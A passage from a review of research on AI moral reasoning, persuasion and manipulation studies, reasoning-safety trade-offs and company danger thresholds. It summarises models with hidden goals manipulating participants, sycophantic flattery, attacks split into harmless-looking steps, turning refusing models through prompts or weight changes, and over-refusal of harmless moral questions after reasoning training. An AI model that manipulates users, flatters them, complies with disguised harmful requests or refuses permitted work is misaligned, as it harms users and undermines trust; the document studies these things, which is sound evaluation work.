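Newer proposals try to measure whether a model's moral judgement is real and reliable. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests that point out the morally important facts in advance, reward the right verdict instead of the reasoning, and rarely check whether a model can recognise when it needs more information. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers mostly check whether a model shares human values and neglect whether it can apply a moral rule to a particular case. For example, a model may value honesty but fail to recognise that a half-truth on a tax return is dishonest.

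*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives an optimistic view of models' ability to notice what matters morally. Adding morally irrelevant noise to the cases changed how many considerations eight models listed, but hardly changed the substance of those considerations.

Decisions seem to be much less stable. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it because of the cost. The study presented each scenario at five levels of seriousness, in five wordings with the same moral content, and ran each combination 100 times.

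To measure stability, they compare how often a model acts under each wording and subtract the variation that chance alone would produce. If $\hat p_k$ is the rate for wording $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all five, the remaining variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{100}\right).$$

If a model recommended the upgrade 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time under the five wordings, its variance would be $0.1 - 0.0025 = 0.0975$, or a typical difference of about 31 percentage points from wording alone. In the worst real case, rewording changed a model's rate by 99 percentage points.

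Libert and colleagues also check that a model doesn't switch back and forth as the stakes rise, that it makes the same choice when given the same situation again, and that it takes an option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit. Their overall score is the geometric mean of the four results. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs.

By design, these conditions don't specify which values a model should have. An agent that always sold the upgrade to the elderly customer could meet all four, provided it stopped when even its employer agreed that it should. The score can therefore show that a model is unreliable, but not whether a reliable model protects people or helps to cheat them.

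### Poor judgement and skilled excuses

Both bad and good moral reasoning in a model can help someone who wants to cheat. If a model reasons poorly, a flimsy excuse may be enough to persuade it to help. Wang and colleagues found that models helped more readily when a request came with a deceptive justification. Models also helped more readily when the request described the user as having a low-prestige job, though the user's job has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. Better moral reasoning should reduce this harm.

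A model that reasons well can do harm by helping people justify cheating. An embezzler might want a convincing account of why the money was owed to him, or an argument to win over a doubtful colleague. Ozer and Nti looked for the justifications that criminologists find among offenders, such as denying responsibility or denying that anyone gets hurt. Answers in which a model chose the dishonest shortcut contained 3.23 of these on average, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The models were explaining their own choices, but a dishonest user could ask for the same kind of justification. Better moral reasoning could make this harm worse, so a rise in a model's score could mean either more risk or less.

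### What a threshold would have to measure

Nobody appears to have proposed a danger threshold for moral reasoning. Libert and colleagues come closest with a "floor", the minimum coherence a model needs before anyone can align it with particular values. They do not set a number for it, and unlike with most capability thresholds, the concern is a model that falls below it.

A useful threshold would limit how often a model helps with requests that it should decline, including disguised ones. An average over wordings would be too lenient, because a dishonest user can keep rephrasing. If a model agrees to one wording in ten, independently of the others, the chance that it agrees to at least one of 20 is

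$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Testers would need to report the share of cheating requests that a model declines under every wording they try. They should also include honest requests on the same subjects, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. A separate test would have to cover the excuses and arguments that a model writes for people who have already decided to cheat.

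Assessors should also run an uplift trial that counts dishonest acts, much as Köbis and colleagues did in their dice experiments. This would detect cheating that people would not have attempted without a machine to do it for them.

Finally, testers should measure how much effort it takes to turn a model that refuses into one that helps. They could take one model at several stages of its alignment training and attack each version in the same way, first with prompts and then by changing its weights. If later versions took less effort to turn, West and Aydin would be right, and developers would have to protect a model's weights more carefully as its moral judgement improved.

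## Moral argument as a means of manipulating people

An embezzler who needs a bookkeeper to approve a false invoice can ask a model for moral arguments to use on her, or have the model talk to her directly. The model could fit its argument to her values. If she cares about loyalty, the argument might be that the money will save her friends' jobs, and if she cares about fairness, that the owners have underpaid everyone for years. If she is already tempted, the model could supply an excuse, such as that every firm in the trade does the same. The embezzler could also present the model as an impartial adviser, perhaps a workplace ethics assistant, while secretly instructing it to favour approval.

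Each approach takes some moral reasoning, but it is less clear that better moral reasoning would make it more successful.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the speaker is open about the aim, gives relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the listener free to weigh them. A manipulator bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

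On this account, manipulation wrongs the bookkeeper even if she refuses to approve the invoice. Akbulut and colleagues call this wrong "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt succeeds and she ends up worse off. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion. Suppose everything the model says about the owners is true, but it doesn't mention that the fraud could bankrupt the firm. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), an article about two large studies of political persuasion, includes a warning that accurate claims can mislead by omission. But every advocate leaves things out, and few people would call them all manipulators.

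A test that counts emotional appeals will also label some honest moral advice as manipulation, because moral arguments often depend on feelings such as guilt. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to guilt as a manipulative technique, but someone who has hurt a friend ought to feel guilty, and saying so may be good advice.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative techniques, while others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

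Straight after the conversation, the researchers measured beliefs and small commitments, such as signing a petition or staking part of a bonus. The results therefore don't show how long any effect lasted. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, so nobody came to real harm.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. The two versions still often had similar effects on beliefs and commitments. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs less than the cards did. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

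How often a model tries to manipulate people is therefore a poor predictor of how often it succeeds. The study also can't show how much of the change came from manipulation, because participants heard ordinary arguments in the same conversations.

### Political persuasion

In the largest set of experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their agreement moved about nine points more, on average, than that of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The study did not measure whether participants' actions changed.

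The researchers also varied how the models argued and how developers had trained them.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---:|
| Training open-weight models to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring arguments to personal information | 0.43 |
| Fitting arguments to the listener's moral values | Below zero |

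The figures for facts and moral values are relative to a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. "Moral reframing", in the last row, is the closest technique to what the embezzler would try on the bookkeeper, and it did worse than the plain instruction. However, the models knew little about each participant, while the embezzler may have known his colleague for years. Telling models to use facts also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

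*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

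The same team measured whether people would act by letting them donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Changing someone's mind and getting them to act may require different methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to models about real petitions. Compared with a neutral AI conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies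 for getting people to sign, though they still added 16.2 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while petition signing rose mainly among those who already did. If fraud works the same way, a half-willing bookkeeper may need only a push, without being convinced that the fraud is right. This comparison is speculative, since signing a petition is a public-spirited act that takes a minute.

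### Advice about right and wrong

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from strict moral rules, and the other from what would produce the greatest overall well-being. People's judgements moved towards their chatbot's outlook. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in how much they favoured rules, and by 0.98 in how much they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, these differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so participants may partly have remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment, the change also affected opinions about social policies.

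*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 53 people. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then secretly argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, they averaged 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

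Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests, but does not prove, that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation for their results, but the study was small and needs repeating.

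A model can also change people's judgement by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model were about one point more sure that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to make amends, than those who talked to the other. The researchers measured people's stated willingness to make amends and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

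Participants also trusted the flattering model more, so people who get an excuse they wanted may come back for another. A model may be biased even without secret instructions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on the same conflict depend heavily on whose point of view the story is told from.

### What the reasoning itself contributes

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing. Some saw the argument behind the advice, while others saw the same advice without it. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a moral adviser.

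| Stated source | Argument included | Said pushing was right after advice to push | Said so after advice not to | Difference in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a large effect, and adding arguments to it made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and justify it to themselves afterwards. However, the participants read short, fixed arguments from a 2022 model about a situation where they had nothing at stake. A manipulator might also need a lot of reasoning to find the right excuse, even if the excuse takes only one sentence.

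In the debating study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited some models to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. But the limit removed only about 30% of the models' effect. With far fewer words, they still matched some of the best debaters in the world, so the quality of their arguments may matter as well as the quantity.

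Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied reasoning more directly in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, but with AI models as the listeners. Showing the listener the persuader's written reasoning raised the success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. Meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore came from length. People may react differently to padding.

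There is good evidence that quantity matters. But none of these experiments had people talk to the same model at both low and high reasoning effort, so it is largely unknown how much a model's private reasoning about its listener contributes.

### Small effects and large numbers

Most participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation they might otherwise have avoided. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36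 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. That is only part of the explanation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was about

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. Users of the persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

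This is strong evidence that paid studies overstate what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. The counter-argument is that even small effects matter when a chatbot reaches millions of people cheaply. In a referendum, a shift of one percentage point could turn 49.5% support into 50.5%. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden chatbot shifted support for a specific payment by the same amount, but their margin of error includes zero. Political campaigns already spend heavily on methods with small effects, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

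Average effects matter less to a fraudster, who needs only a few people to say yes. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help, 50,000 automated conversations would produce about 50 accomplices. An experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss an effect that rare.

An AI can also find openings to influence people more easily when they come to it for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an AI assistant tried to persuade them, 61.1% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search engine. The choice was real but easy to influence, because most people have little reason to resist being steered towards one book over another.

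### What a hazard test should record

Testers need an act that is dishonest but does little damage. They could use the dice game from Köbis and colleagues' experiments, in which people earn more by misreporting their rolls. Some participants would first talk to a model instructed to justify cheating. The testers would record what participants believe about cheating, what they say they will do and what they report, then repeat the game some weeks later without the model.

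Comparison groups should have a neutral conversation, hear the same excuses for cheating from a person, or get permission to cheat without any reasons. To isolate the effect of reasoning, testers should run one model at low and high reasoning effort while keeping the number of words and factual claims the same. They should also vary how much the model knows about the listener and whether it was trained in persuasion.

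To help separate persuasion from manipulation, testers should log false claims, important omissions and pressure tactics, and ask participants whether they noticed the model's aim. They should then reveal that aim and ask whether participants still accept the argument. Participants who still accept it were more likely persuaded by reasons than those who feel tricked, although embarrassment could affect their answers.

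The results should separate people who were already tempted from those who weren't, and state how often the model refused to manipulate anyone. They should also include cost. If each approach costs $c$, a share $r$ of people respond, and the conversation raises the rate of cheating from $p_0$ to $p_1$, each additional dishonest act costs

$$\frac{c}{r(p_1-p_0)}.$$

If each approach costs 10 cents, 5% of people respond, and cheating among them rises from 10% to 12%, each additional person who cheats costs the manipulator \$100. That would be a low price for a bookkeeper's approval of a large false invoice, so an average effect of two percentage points could do serious harm even though it might look harmless in a report.

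## Whether better reasoning also recognises danger

Tests of robot planning and of harmful requests give only limited support to the idea that better reasoning helps a model notice when it is planning something harmful, such as a burglary. If better reasoning reliably had this effect, models would become harder to misuse as they improved, and a high reasoning score would be partly reassuring.

### Plans that work and plans that are safe

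In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to write plans for robots. In one example, a person tells a household robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The obvious plan is to put the knife on the table, which obeys the instruction but leaves the knife within the child's reach. A safe plan is to put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The model receives a list of possible actions and the facts of the scene, including that the child is near the table, but no information about which actions are dangerous.

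Software then works through the plan step by step with a danger counter $d$, which starts at zero. If step $i$ can cause harm, it has a danger condition, such as a child being near the table, and a penalty $\delta_i$:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1}+\delta_i & \text{if the danger condition holds,} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A plan is feasible if every step is possible and the last one reaches the goal. A feasible plan is safe if the counter is still at zero at the end. The same plan always gets the same verdict, because no person or AI model has to judge it.

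A model that plans badly would score low on safety even if it noticed every danger. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a third score, "safety intention", for which the software pretends that each step is possible and checks only whether the plan triggers a danger. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a feasible plan, $S$ the share with a safe one and $I$ the share that avoid danger on this third score, then across the 23 models

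$$S \approx F \times I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F - S \approx F \times (1 - I).$$

The second expression is the share of tasks for which the model writes a working but dangerous plan. If half of a model's working plans are dangerous, and the share of tasks for which it writes a working plan rises from 50% to 100%, the share with a dangerous working plan rises from 25% to 50%.

The table shows some of the results on 1,044 difficult tasks.

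| Model | Plan works | Works and is safe | Works but is dangerous | Avoids danger, whether or not it works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking off | 51.4% | 19.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking on | 99.3% | 56.3% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 71.6% |
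| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 18.5% | 81.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a working plan for all but 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on 28.3% of tasks. Among the 18 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to the share of working plans and only 4.5 points to the share that avoided danger. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

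The third score may overrate weak planners' ability to notice danger. Qwen3-235B with thinking on avoided danger in 56.3% of its plans, and 15.9% of its plans worked, so the formula predicts safe plans for 9.0% of tasks, but the actual figure was 3.3%. One possible explanation is that a muddled plan may avoid danger by accident, because the robot never reaches the dangerous step. Another is that safe plans usually need an extra step, which gives a weak planner another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and always agreed with the software about whether the model had tried to avoid the danger, which favours the second explanation. If some plans do avoid danger by accident, the ability to notice danger may improve with model size by more than 4.5 points.

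The percentages are also specific to these tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard, so an ordinary household request would probably go wrong less often. But the task descriptions contain almost nothing irrelevant, while real homes contain many distractions. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 useless actions to some tasks, GPT-5-mini still wrote working plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points.

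### From accidents to misuse

The robot tasks measure accidents, in which nobody wants the child to get hurt. A criminal's request is different because the danger lies in the user's intent, which the user may hide.

In both situations, a model can still plan well but overlook a danger that follows from facts it already has. This helps anyone who splits an attack into steps that each look harmless, as the operators of the espionage campaign did with Claude. The robot tests also suggest that models are worse at noticing dangers that depend on other people's expectations. GPT-5 wrote safe plans for 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of those with social ones, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. A sensor could detect the effects of a spill or a collision, but a model has to infer consent and good timing, and recognising a fraudster or a stalker takes more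 of that kind of inference than keeping a knife away from a child.

The failure rates for robot planning do not carry over to criminal requests, because many companies train models to refuse such requests, while no company has documented training any of these models to plan safely for robots. Recognising a danger prevents misuse only if the model then declines to help. A model that can tell which arrangement of a kitchen is dangerous can also recommend that arrangement to someone who wants it.

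### Switching written reasoning on

Some models let a user turn written reasoning on or off, and comparing the two settings nearly isolates the effect of reasoning. In the robot tests, turning it on raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's rate of safe plans from 19.0% to 56.3%. It also raised the rate of plans that worked but were dangerous from 32.4% to 43.0%, because so many more plans worked. Two Qwen3 models planned worse with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

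*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 openly harmful requests, in six categories and at three levels of severity. GPT-4o split each model's written reasoning into short passages and labelled them, for example as inferring what the user wants, pointing out a legal or ethical problem, or giving harmful content. It also rated the final answers from 0 to 3 for how harmful they were and, separately, for how easily someone could act on them.

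The comparison of thinking on and off covers only the Qwen3 family. Thinking made the smallest model's answers riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer because they refused more often and gave answers that were less usable. In the largest model, Qwen3-235B, thinking made answers more harmful and easier to act on. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model treats a malicious request as a reasonable hypothetical and answers it well.

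That explanation is plausible, but a single large model is weak evidence that size causes the problem. The DeepSeek-R1 family shows the opposite pattern. Its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, had the best overall safety score of the seven Gao and colleagues tested, although they did not also test it with thinking turned off.

Models that recognised harmful intent early generally gave less harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 19 models. This is the best evidence for the hope that better reasoning also recognises danger, though GPT-4o rated both the recognition and the harmfulness, and many of the models are closely related. The link was weakest where misuse is most technical. On cyberattacks and privacy, models often recognised the user's intent and still gave the most usable answers of any category.

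A model may also decide whether to refuse before it has done much reasoning, in which case longer reasoning would mostly support a decision already made. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the opening of the written reasoning usually determines whether a model refuses or complies, and that the rest rarely changes the outcome. Training methods intended to make reasoning models safer changed their behaviour largely by making them refuse too much.

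*ThinkSafe* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It trained Qwen3 models on examples of refusals, with and without the reasoning behind each refusal. Leaving out the reasoning made the models less safe and cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tests from 77.2% to 57.8%. The two findings are compatible, because a model may learn what to refuse from the reasoning in its training examples, even if writing more reasoning later seldom changes its decision.

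### Turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model

Developers often make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary one that already refuses harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models of the same size, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning models came from three kinds of training: imitating written solutions, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a stronger one.

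In the paper's summary of results, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rises from 49.8% to 70.8%, while the share of harmful requests that the models resist falls from 80% to 20%. The safety figure covers only distilled models, which DeepSeek made from base versions that had not had the ordinary models' safety training. Some of the gap may therefore come from that missing training rather than from learning to reason.

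The other results depend heavily on the kind of training.

| Average result | Ordinary models | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity score when told to avoid toxic language | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

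Distillation even improved privacy. When worked examples showed the model how to decline, distilled models revealed personal details in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for ordinary models. Models trained by imitation revealed them in 82.7%. The summary's figures for toxicity, ethics and privacy come from the imitation models, which did worst on all three, so it overstates the average harm from learning to reason.

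Some of the responses counted as refusals may also be failures to answer in the required form. The smallest imitation model "refused" every short moral question when it had no examples to follow and none when it had five. A sudden change in its moral caution seems a less likely explanation.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour. If $Q$ is the ordinary model's probability for a response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P$ is the reasoning model's, they measure the distance as

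$$D = E_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

On harmless moral questions, the distance for the smallest models was 19 after reinforcement learning, 27 after distillation and 410 after imitation, which also did the most damage. The distance grows with the length of the response, so a model that writes long responses can seem to have changed a lot even when each word is only slightly less expected. A large distance is a useful warning to look more closely, but Kini and colleagues do not present it as proof of a cause.

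The study is good evidence that developers can't assume a model will still refuse harmful requests after training in reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers can add more safety training afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort, for instance, avoided danger more often than any other model in the robot tests.

### Knowledge, resistance and usable answers

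If assessors can't infer a model's safety from its reasoning ability, they have to measure safety separately, and safety has several parts. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on three of these parts in chemistry and biology.

The first is knowledge. Each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options. Jin and colleagues use item response theory to turn the answers into an ability score, adjusted for the one-in-four chance of guessing right. Only 304 of the questions are about specific hazards, and the rest test the ordinary science a beginner would need first.

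The second part is resistance to misuse. An automated opponent held conversations of five rounds with each model and pressed harder as they went on, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well the target held out, from 0 to 100. For the third part, Jin and colleagues sent 200 open-ended requests and recorded how often the model gave no answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the remaining answers for how complete and practical they were. If a model withholds a share $r$ of its answers and the others have an average severity of $h$, its expected harm per request is

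$$(1-r) \times h.$$

This is a number of points on a scoring scale and not a probability that anyone comes to harm.

The three parts were weakly to moderately related. The correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and resistance, 0.469 between knowledge and the severity of answers, and 0.326 between resistance and severity. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but their resistance scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Models that were hard to persuade did not give milder answers when they complied.

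With only 12 models, these correlations are very uncertain. None was statistically significant after correction for testing several correlations, and the plausible range for the first runs from 0.02 to 0.88. Scoring errors also tend to make related measures look unrelated. GPT-4o-mini ranked answers roughly as three human experts did, but its severity scores were 18.4 points higher on average, while the 12 models differed by only 8.6 points. The safest reading is that no one part can stand in for the others, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to show this.

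### Why a single danger score would mislead

The next table gives results for four of the models in *FUSE*.

| Model | Biology questions right | Resistance | Answers withheld | Severity of the rest | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
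| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly the same expected harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered everything, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld about a tenth of its answers but was more useful in the rest. A regulator who saw only the expected harm in the last column would have no reason to treat the two models differently, but a criminal who needs only one good answer would prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

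GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also almost level. GPT-5.5 mostly refused in words, while nearly all of the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 withheld were blank, which suggests that a separate filter had removed them. If the blank responses had been answers of each model's usual severity, expected harm would be 66.3 for GPT-5.5 and 77.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking therefore depends on the filter, which a company can change without changing the model.

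Adding the parts together would require deciding how many points of resistance make up for a given amount of knowledge, and nobody has shown how to set that rate. Combined scores can also hide odd choices. For example, the overall safety score in *SafeRBench* counts long answers with long sentences as a sign of safety awareness, so a model can gain points by replying to a harmful request at greater length.

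The robot tests show the same problem in a simpler form. Llama-3.2-3B ranks last on safe plans, with 0.0%, far behind DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking on. But Llama's plans almost never work, so only 0.5% of its tasks end in a harmful plan that a robot could carry out, compared with 43.0% for DeepSeek.

Neither knowledge nor resistance measures reasoning, so Jin and colleagues' results can't show which part improves or worsens when a model reasons more. Researchers could find out by scoring one model on all three at low and high reasoning effort, with the filter off. If more effort raised resistance and left the severity of answers unchanged, better reasoning would act as a safeguard. If it mainly made the answers more usable, developers would need stronger safeguards before letting the model reason for longer.

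## Danger thresholds in company policies and law

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though no single score measures how dangerous it is. Many companies now base that decision partly on written capability thresholds, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. Three of these policies come from the companies with the strongest public models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 but still applied it in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4.

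### What the thresholds describe

The table covers OpenAI's and Google's misuse thresholds, with the companies' own words in quotation marks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A "hardened" system is a well-protected one.

| Subject | Level | A model crosses it if it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
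| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| CBRN | Google, tracked | helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Safeguards, and an assessment of the remaining risk |
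| CBRN | Google, critical | helps the same people enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, plus a written safety case and tighter security |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model itself in large-scale internal use |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt, as for biology |
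| Cyberattacks | Google, critical | gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm | As for critical CBRN |
| Manipulation | Google, critical (exploratory) | can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, adding severe harm | As for critical CBRN |

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of the harms in earlier sections, such as exposing a whistleblower or falsifying a tax return, would therefore not count as severe, however easy a model made them.

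Both companies compare a model with a world before modern AI. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is the absence of generative AI. This keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each of four successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 30% over the previous one, no single increase would look dramatic, but the fourth model would nearly triple the original chance.

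OpenAI no longer has a threshold for manipulation. In the first version of its framework, the Critical level required content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act against a belief or interest of their own, as quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The framework now tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow changes in opinion are unlikely to meet the last condition. According to the commentary, society must respond too, but that is not a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking the danger.

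Google's manipulation threshold is also hard to apply. The conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues moved political opinions by about nine points out of 100, but the framework does not define how large a change counts as "substantial". Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

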